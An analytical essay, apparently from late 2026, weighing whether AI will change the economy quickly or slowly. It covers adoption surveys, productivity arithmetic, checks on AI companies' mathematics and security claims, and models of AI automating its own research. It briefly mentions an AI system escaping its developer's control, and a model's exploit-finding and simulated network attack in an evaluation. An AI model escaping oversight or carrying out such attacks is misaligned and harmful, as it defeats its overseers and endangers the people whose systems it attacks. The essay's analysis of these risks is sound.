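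On this view, sepsis predictors and criminal risk scores are outdated examples of AI. A hospital had to buy such a tool, install it and train staff, so the hospital's caution determined how quickly it was adopted, but a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. Alexander, himself a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. He also cites a survey in which use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year, and another in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

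He also objects to measuring importance by hours. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and one session with a chatbot could supply a government's tariff policy. (Some media reported that this had happened in April 2025. The government denied it.)

The reply's main argument is that better AI will remove the bottlenecks. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, sometimes after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed must reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data. Its learning efficiency could improve, and the AI Futures Project sees no reason for that to stop at the human level. An AI company with a superintelligent system could also use it to influence officials and cut red tape. The group accepts that robots and factory conversions face higher barriers, but doesn't think these are insurmountable.

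The driving example is good evidence that learning need not take decades, but weaker evidence that approval can be quick. A teenager with sixteen years' experience of the physical world gets a licence after a short test, but a company that wants to put thousands of identical automated drivers on the road has to show that they rarely kill anyone. That takes many miles of driving, however quickly the system learned.

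### Premises the two sides don't share

Alexander's group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years of the reply, after which arguments about what AI can't do will be out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor think the AI community is nowhere close to such a loop, and say it wouldn't lead to superintelligence anyway. The limits they emphasize are laws, institutions and unfinished experiments, which redesigning the software can't remove.

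They also disagree about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the idea incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think both tasks involve too much chance for extra computation to help much. Alexander sees no reason for the limit of ability to be exactly the level of today's best people, since better people have repeatedly surpassed the previous best.

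If an AI system could out-plan and out-argue every official, it could overcome some of the red tape that slows adoption; otherwise, the red tape will remain. The disagreement about superintelligence is therefore also about how quickly AI will spread through the economy, which helps explain why adoption figures rarely change anyone's mind.

*Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis by Second Thoughts, argues that the case for slow change depends on a prediction that AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies can't be developed quickly, and on people choosing to stay in the loop even when leaving it would save time. That choice looks fragile, because a few careless firms could outcompete the rest, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws.

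### Who uses AI, and how much

Surveys of doctors show how easily the two camps can misunderstand each other. Alexander's figure of 76% makes it sound as if AI has transformed the profession. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Much of the other use was for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The two surveys must have asked different questions or reached different doctors, and neither figure is very useful without the question that was asked.

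Intensity matters as much as the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The study put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures are exactly a quarter of the shares of hours, so the calculation amounts to:

productivity gain = share of hours × gain per hour, with a gain per hour of 25%

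Todd's later figure, 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, would give a productivity gain of about 1.4% if tasks and hours were interchangeable. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that is under half a point a year, small enough to be hidden by normal variation in productivity statistics. A 10% gain would require either 40% of working hours at the same benefit, or a benefit of 175% in the hours already covered. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about how slowly the share of hours can rise, while the AI Futures Project expects the benefit in those hours to jump.

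*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the question unchanged. Half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years if the share kept rising by the same number of points a year, or in less than three if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. A shop where one employee uses AI counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt a department around it, so the figures are a poor measure of how much each firm uses AI.

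Revenue is the best evidence for those who expect fast change, because it reflects how heavily customers use AI as well as how many customers there are. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. Few products have ever grown that fast. But Todd puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 at $100 billion a year, which is only about a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, and many of their customers are abroad.

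### Profits, software and jobs

Large firms are trying AI agents faster than they are profiting from them. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Profit is an imperfect measure of usefulness, though. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs with the same tool, competition may pass the savings to customers and leave profits unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worse possibility in law and scientific research, where rivals use AI to outdo one another and society gains little. McKinsey's figure would not capture either case.

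Researchers can study software more closely because they can count both the code and the products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A standard formula for bottlenecks shows how this can happen. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by:

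total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If we take the largest increase in coding, 180%, as the speed-up, k is 2.8. For the total to be 1.3, s must be about 0.36, so coding makes up roughly a third of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The estimate is rough, because 180% is the top of a range and more coding activity isn't the same as time saved, but it shows why a large gain at one stage can raise final output only modestly.

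Both camps can accept this arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the remaining two-thirds (deciding what to build, checking it, getting people to use it) to resist automation for a long time. Alexander and his colleagues expect AI to take over those parts too, so s approaches 1 and the bottleneck disappears. The flat downloads are harder for those who expect rapid change to explain, since better programmers don't give users more time to try new software.

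Evidence on employment is the most disputed. In an August 2026 update of their Stanford research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Both sides can quote from the title, which begins *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*.

The 19% is a relative difference between groups, so it doesn't mean that AI eliminated a fifth of these jobs. If employment among the peers had grown by 10%, for example, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen by about 11%. Causes other than AI could also produce a gap. Technology companies, which employ many young people in exposed jobs, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The effects of those causes should fade, so a gap that keeps widening would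 point more clearly to AI.

Even a real effect would fit both theories. Firms usually find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff, so either a slow change or a fast one would probably affect young workers first. Narayanan and Kapoor's view also allows for job losses. They mention substantial losses among copywriters and translators, and Narayanan writes in his slides that the internet "decimated" some professions while most workers just used it.

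### Predictions for 2027 to 2029

So far, AI has had small effects on output and jobs while revenue has reached record levels, which is consistent with both theories. The AI Futures Project expects that to change only once AI automates AI research, which it now forecasts for 2027.

Neither side has published economic forecasts that can be compared line by line with the other's, so the table lists forecasts inferred from each side's arguments.

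| | If diffusion sets the pace | If AI removes its own bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Daily life and the economy look much as they did in 2025 | An AI company could do without human researchers, but the wider economy may still look ordinary |
| 2028–2029 | Use spreads and deepens; productivity grows a little faster; effects on jobs differ widely by sector | AI far exceeds experts; governments and armed forces depend on it; growth or employment leaves its normal range |
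| Strong evidence against | A sudden change across many sectors soon after a new model appears | Automated AI research running for two years with little effect outside AI companies |

Revenue may provide an earlier test. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. If the combined $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic tripled every year from July 2026, it would reach $2.7 trillion by the middle of 2029, about 9% of present US output. Customers could hardly spend that much on experiments, so they would have to be using AI to replace paid labour or to sell much more. That would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, which requires revenue growth to slow well before then.

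### If the decisive changes happen inside AI companies

The AI Futures Project's scenario depends on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, rather than by ordinary firms. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their own newest models. Nearly every speed limit in Narayanan's slides is weak for these companies. They can improve their own research without persuading a hospital board or waiting for a new law.

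Narayanan and Kapoor have two answers. First, they argue that AI research has bottlenecks too, including computing power, cost and data that can only come from the outside world. This is an empirical claim that outsiders have only begun to test. Second, they believe that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, so a very capable system confined to a laboratory changes little. The force of this answer depends on what someone is worried about. Slow diffusion would delay much of the good that a superhuman researcher could do, because a cure still needs clinical trials and a robot still needs a factory. It would do much less to delay a cyberattack, as the May 2026 post acknowledges, or the escape of a system that its developer could no longer control.

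The authors have always acknowledged that they could be wrong about self-improvement. In a 2025 essay on AGI, they wrote that self-improvement might be possible and might have sudden effects even while most of the economy adapted slowly, and they called for early warning systems to detect it. Census surveys and profit reports can't detect it, because a company could automate most of its own research without affecting either.

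## Company claims and what checks of them found

Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside an AI company, so they often have to rely on what it chooses to announce. Sceptics discount these announcements because the companies gain from seeming close to AGI. Investors pay more for shares in a company that they expect to dominate a huge market. Customers would rather sign a long contract with the likely leader, and officials listen more closely to an executive whose product may soon affect national security. (Some critics think that even the warnings of danger are marketing.)

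Two of this autumn's mathematics claims drew suspicion of this kind. In his blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University describes OpenAI as trying to justify a valuation of over $1 trillion. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after the company's shares began trading in November. He had consulted Amodei first and acknowledged that people could take a cynical view of the timing, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. He says he had the result four days before he announced it. Because the announcement came after the flotation, it could not have raised the offer price, although it could still have influenced later buyers.

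But the companies also see unreleased systems first, so a reader who dismisses every company claim as hype can miss early signs of progress. OpenAI started training a new model on August 28, 2026, and within eleven days announced that it had solved a famous problem. Nobody outside the company could have known such a model existed. In August, three months before Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic reported that a Claude model it hadn't yet released had made progress on an older result connected with the Riemann hypothesis, according to Gulf News.

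### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions that he had missed.

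Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. Finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians, but it's very different from solving the problems. The claim was quickly disproved because it named specific problems that the person who kept the list could look up.

Later events did not follow the pattern of this episode. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

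In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing problems. The company said each had cost less than $2,000 to find. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

### Navier–Stokes

The Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations is whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that this can happen. An unreleased model, running as about 10,000 agents at once, took 88 hours to find a proof. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the result into Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and verifying it.

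Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from basic axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Anyone can rerun the check, so nobody has to trust the company about the logic. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took OpenAI's decision not to claim the $1 million prize as a sign of doubt, partly because the proof applies an outside force to the fluid. That inference is weak because the official problem has four versions, and the two that ask for a breakdown, C and D, allow a smooth force. OpenAI says it has proved both. A breakdown without any force would be a stronger result, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed one in November.

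The written version of OpenAI's proof is less secure than the Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they don't contain the same argument. In one place the paper states, for a function F and an operation N⁻¹ on it:

size of N⁻¹F, up to m derivatives ≤ constant × size of F, up to m + 4 derivatives

The closest theorem in the Lean code is a weaker result, since it needs m + 5 derivatives of F, and its proof uses a different method. Elsewhere, both a bound and the argument for it differ.

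In an elementary example from the same study, a user gave Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the user asked for a Lean version, Astra used the correct factors and produced a valid proof of the theorem, even though the user's argument was wrong.

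Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The theorem therefore looks secure, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper will have to check it line by line.

Lean can't show where the ideas came from, either. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, with help from Claude and from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. In a statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions and got no answer.

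OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It accepts that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products could have helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. If that happened, the result would be weaker evidence of what a model can discover by itself. Outsiders can't tell whether it happened without seeing the training data.

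### The 722 manuscripts and Yang–Mills

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. This time it also said how many problems it had set the model, which was about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing for about 9% of them.

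OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts less than a day after releasing them, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

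Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is 0.4%, but it's too early to treat that as the error rate. OpenAI found these mistakes in its own review, and it said it had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

Outside experts have only begun to read the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) ("An error forces OpenAI to withdraw three mathematical studies"). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

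The best result in the batch has had more scrutiny. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs where it equals zero) determine how far the number of primes differs from its average. Under the Riemann hypothesis, every zero apart from some well-understood ones has a real part of exactly one-half. The weaker "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" is that the real parts of these other zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1.

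Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through a proof of this weaker claim. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying the proof would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the top prize for mathematicians under 40.

OpenAI was more secretive about its next major claim, made on October 26, that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory. This means showing that the equations physicists use for three of the four known forces rest on solid mathematics. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five outside physicists, convened by the company, assessed the work. On November 10 the physicists said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. They still haven't released the written proof, which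 they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

Woit's objection is about definitions. Under the official problem statement, a proof of "weak existence", which is what he thinks OpenAI has produced, isn't enough. The solver must also prove further properties, such as a "mass gap", meaning the theory has no massless particles. OpenAI hasn't claimed to prove a mass gap, and described its result as part of the Millennium problem. It also announced larger results about the Standard Model of particle physics, but Woit says the committee had released nothing on those.

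Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, calls the proof a "very important milestone". That can be true even if Woit is right that the announcement misled people about how much of the problem OpenAI had solved.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced his proof on November 20. He released no conventional paper, only 17 million lines of Lean code that he had produced with an internal version of Claude. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers and developers certified that the proof is correct. They had confirmed four things:

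- the formal statement is right, because it was already in Mathlib, a shared library that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted;
- the code compiles, as dozens of people found when they ran it;
- the code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools;
- the logic is valid, according to Lean's own kernel and several separately written checkers.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. The volunteers also ran the checks on an exported copy, in case the original code contained something malicious.

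This is better evidence than OpenAI had for Navier–Stokes when it made its announcement, because people with no stake in Anthropic had written the formal statement beforehand and organised the checks. Bastounis and colleagues' objection doesn't apply yet, because there is no written proof for the code to contradict.

Some reports hadn't caught up. Common Dreams was still calling the claim unverified after the certificate came out.

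The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version. No one has published a full human-readable account, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, hasn't decided whether to award it. The rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, and the institute's president says the rules date from "a pre-AI era". Mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI.

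By early December the main claims stood as follows.

| Claim | What outsiders have confirmed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with a force (OpenAI) | The theorem, through the Lean proof | Whether the written proof is correct |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown without a force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | Nothing, as of November 22 | The whole proof |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (OpenAI) | The proof, which experts have worked through | How much further its methods go |
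| The other October manuscripts (OpenAI) | A few, so far | Any errors in the unverified half |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | The Lean proof, by a committee OpenAI convened | Whether it meets the official definition; the mass gap |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | The statement and the proof | A human explanation; the prize |

The entry for Alpöge and Buckmaster comes from Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

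These results show that Eric Schmidt was right when he forecast in 2025 that AI would soon solve important open problems in mathematics. Marcus had dismissed the forecast as fantasy, while Todd counts Schmidt among the few who predicted this. Other forecasters were also too cautious. According to Understanding AI, even after Navier–Stokes, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

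The implications for AGI are less clear. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge's expertise played a major role in the Riemann proof, as he repeatedly tried to steer Claude towards the result. He also says Claude eventually left him behind. By contrast, almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt, which makes them better evidence that a model can work without an expert's guidance. But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI, since a computer can check a finished proof. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematics problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

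### Who writes the code

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. The deadline for the 90% forecast was therefore September 2025.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. For the software industry as a whole, the forecast was wrong. Google's chief executive had said that spring that AI wrote well over 30% of the company's new code.

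In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. However, *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, gave a figure of over 80% for the code the company merged (accepted into its software) in May. The two statements may use different measures, but the May figure doesn't clearly reach 90%, even eight months after the deadline.

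The gap between 80% and 90% is also larger than it sounds, because AI's output more than doubles relative to people's, from four lines for every line a person writes to nine.

Still, the direction of the forecast was right. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, so it rose to over 80% in little more than a year. Anyone who expected in 2025 that the share would stay low would have been further from the truth, at least about Anthropic.

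The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much work it saves. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day. If AI writes 80 of them, she can use the time she saves for something else. If she still writes all 100 and AI adds 400 lines of tests and small tools that she wouldn't otherwise have written, AI's share is also 80%, but she hasn't saved any time. If checking the extra lines takes an hour, she has lost time.

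Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job. For decades, compilers have produced nearly all the instructions that processors run, and programmers haven't disappeared. Amodei said in the same talk that people would still have to specify what a program should do and make design decisions. He didn't say that AI writing 90% of code meant it would do 90% of programmers' work, but the figure attracted attention largely because it was easy to read that way.

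It would be more useful to measure how much longer the same work takes without AI. METR tried to measure this in trials with outside developers and found much smaller effects than the share of code written by AI suggests.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it could find and exploit security flaws. The company said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected organisations access so they could fix their software first.

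Outsiders could inspect only a few examples, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Critics noted that the evidence for "thousands" of serious flaws rested partly on a sample. Security professionals had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. That is a good result, but Anthropic hired the reviewers, and the other reports still needed checking.

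The security company AISLE concluded that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than it seemed. It gave small, cheap models the sections of code that contained some of Anthropic's showcase flaws, and many of the models spotted the same problems. But finding the right section is much of the difficulty, because a large program has millions of lines and almost none contain a serious flaw. AISLE also sells AI security tools, so it had its own interest in the result.

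The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own evaluation soon after the announcement. Mythos Preview completed 73% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

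The model had only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target. The results from AISI, which doesn't sell AI, support Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance. They don't test the claim about thousands of flaws, which only the disclosure and repair of those flaws can confirm.

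Anthropic made some of that later check possible by publishing cryptographic fingerprints of reports that it couldn't yet release. When it discloses a flaw, anyone can compare the report with its fingerprint and confirm that the report already existed in April.

### What makes a claim checkable

The Erdős claim was false, and Amodei's forecast was too early for Anthropic and wrong for the industry. The figure for the share of code written by AI can be accurate and still mislead people about work, and if Woit is right, the Yang–Mills announcement misled people in a similar way. The Riemann proof and the central Navier–Stokes theorem have held up, as has the claim that Mythos Preview was a large step forward. These are some of the most famous claims of the past two years, so they can't show how often companies are right. But Anthropic and OpenAI had much the same motives for the true claims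 as for the false ones, so a company's motive is a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true.

Outsiders could test the claims that held up. Anyone could run the Lean proofs, and AISI had access to Mythos Preview. Access is less useful when the company controls the terms. OpenAI chose the physicists who assessed its Yang–Mills proof, and other mathematicians can't compare the code with the written argument until somebody releases it.

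Most of the misleading claims depended on a loose definition. Weil used "open" in his post differently from how Bloom used it on his website. It was unclear whose code the "90% of code" claim covered, or whether it included code that people threw away. Alpöge's proof didn't have this problem because the exact statement of the hypothesis was in a public library before he started.

Companies also rarely report their failures. Success on ten problems would be astonishing if the model had tried only ten, but much less so if it had tried 10,000. OpenAI didn't disclose how many problems its model had tried in its August release but did in October, which makes the later release more informative despite its errors. OpenAI also gave some of this context when it announced its Navier–Stokes result, saying that the agents had first tried all six open Millennium problems. After the agents solved a related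 problem about the Euler equations, OpenAI moved them off the other five to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, which they then solved.

Outsiders can prevent selective reporting by choosing a fixed set of problems, so that readers see the failures as well as the successes. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians issued First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at all ten. The company thought at least five were probably right, and it conceded that another, which it had at first believed, was wrong.

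Even when a result has been verified, forecasters still have unanswered questions about the system that produced it. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes and October results, it had not released the models that produced them, so mathematicians could check the answers but couldn't repeat the search, vary the prompts or find out how often it fails.

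## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies say their models already help them build better models. This is the company claim that matters most to short timelines, but nobody can check it with a Lean proof. The AI Futures Project moved its date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 largely because METR agreed with the claim after studying Anthropic's internal records. But AI can speed up research without causing progress to keep accelerating on its own.

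### A model of the feedback loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard equation that economists use for research in any industry. In its simplest form it is:

g = k · L^λ · S^(−β)

S is the level of the software, which doubles when a company can train an equally able model with half the computing power. g is the growth rate of S, L is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 0.5, quadrupling S halves the growth rate for the same effort.

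When people do all the research, a company has to keep hiring just to stop β from slowing it down. Now suppose AI does the research, so that L grows in proportion to S. With the constants combined, the formula becomes:

g = k · S^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so it takes 87% as long if λ is 0.2 above β and 115% as long if λ is 0.2 below. The table shows how this affects the time needed for a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) when the first doubling takes six months.

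| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 87% | 2.9 years |
| 0 | 100% | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 115% | 10 years |

At +0.2, doubling times shrink so fast that S would become infinite in just under four years, though some physical limit would stop it first. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this case. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. At −0.2 he would be wrong, because progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

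Even then, AI would make a large difference. If β is 0.6 and research effort never grows, each doubling takes 52% longer than the last, and the thousandfold improvement takes about 61 years instead of ten.

If software and research effort have both grown steadily, λ/β can be roughly estimated by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies rose two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025 and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If we assume from these figures that research effort triples each year, λ/β depends on which of their estimates of software progress is right.

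| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Computing needed to match GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | 0.85 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole process, on a newer estimate | 2.1 |

A ratio above 1 means the loop would accelerate, and the estimates range from below 1 to above it. Some of the gains attributed to software may also have depended on bigger computers. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining methods improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

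### Scarce chips and slow experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models. By one estimate, only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other work that never reached a public product. If AI increases the number of researchers but not the number of chips, each researcher will have less computing power for experiments.

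Adding experimental computing power, E, to the formula shows how much this could matter:

g = k · (L^a · E^(1−a))^λ · S^(−β)

Here a is the weight of thinking and coding relative to computing power. Take λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, so that the difference is +0.2 and the loop accelerates. If a is 0.5 and the company can't get more chips, the exponent on S becomes 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.6, or −0.2. The same researchers with the same ideas now make slower and slower progress. (These values are only an illustration, since nobody has measured them well.)

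Even that version assumes that plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce chips. If every project needs a fixed amount of computing, extra researchers only lengthen the queue for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. Waiting for experiments also limits the speed-up. If the waiting takes up half of a project's time, AI that does everything else instantly would only halve the project's length.

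Other shortages could weaken the loop in similar ways. AI may run out of good data, or lack the judgement to choose promising experiments. It may also be much better at some parts of the work than others, which can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that process cannot raise the figure above 2. Someone watching early in the spurt would see progress accelerate and might reasonably expect the acceleration to continue.

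Better models can also speed up AI research by bringing in revenue that buys more chips. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), written before METR's report, found that the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. This combined growth rate can rise even if neither main company is growing faster than before. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it increases. Once Anthropic makes up most of the total, whether the acceleration lasts will depend on Anthropic's own growth rate.

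In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At the public trend of 14 points a year, a gain of 9% a point multiplies research productivity by 3.3 in a year, and a gain of 15% would multiply it by 7.1.

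The 9% may be too high, since people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. But the return has been increasing, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out its crossing the threshold soon. Their model also allows for a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. Tadepalli's objection to forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 relies on much the same possibility.

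### What the companies measure

Anthropic publishes the most direct figure, the R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

In a post quoted by thezvi, Todd extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% late that year. An S-shaped curve through the same points, which is common for shares that rise from near 0% to near 100%, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027. The last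 tasks may be the hardest to automate, in which case both curves rise too fast.

The index measures work rather than progress. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects but produce much less than a quarter of the important results. Narayanan makes a similar point when he says that delegating tasks isn't the same as automating the process.

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), one of the researchers behind METR's time horizon, argues from this figure that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. He says that others at METR disagree.

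In the simplest version of the argument, research is an equal mixture of coding and everything else. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or 2.8 times. A sceptic might answer that the other work is a strict bottleneck, so extra code adds nothing. In that case, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding would have no use for more than twice as much code, even if AI wrote it instantly. An eightfold rise is hard to reconcile with this view, unless people are writing code they would once have thought not worth writing.

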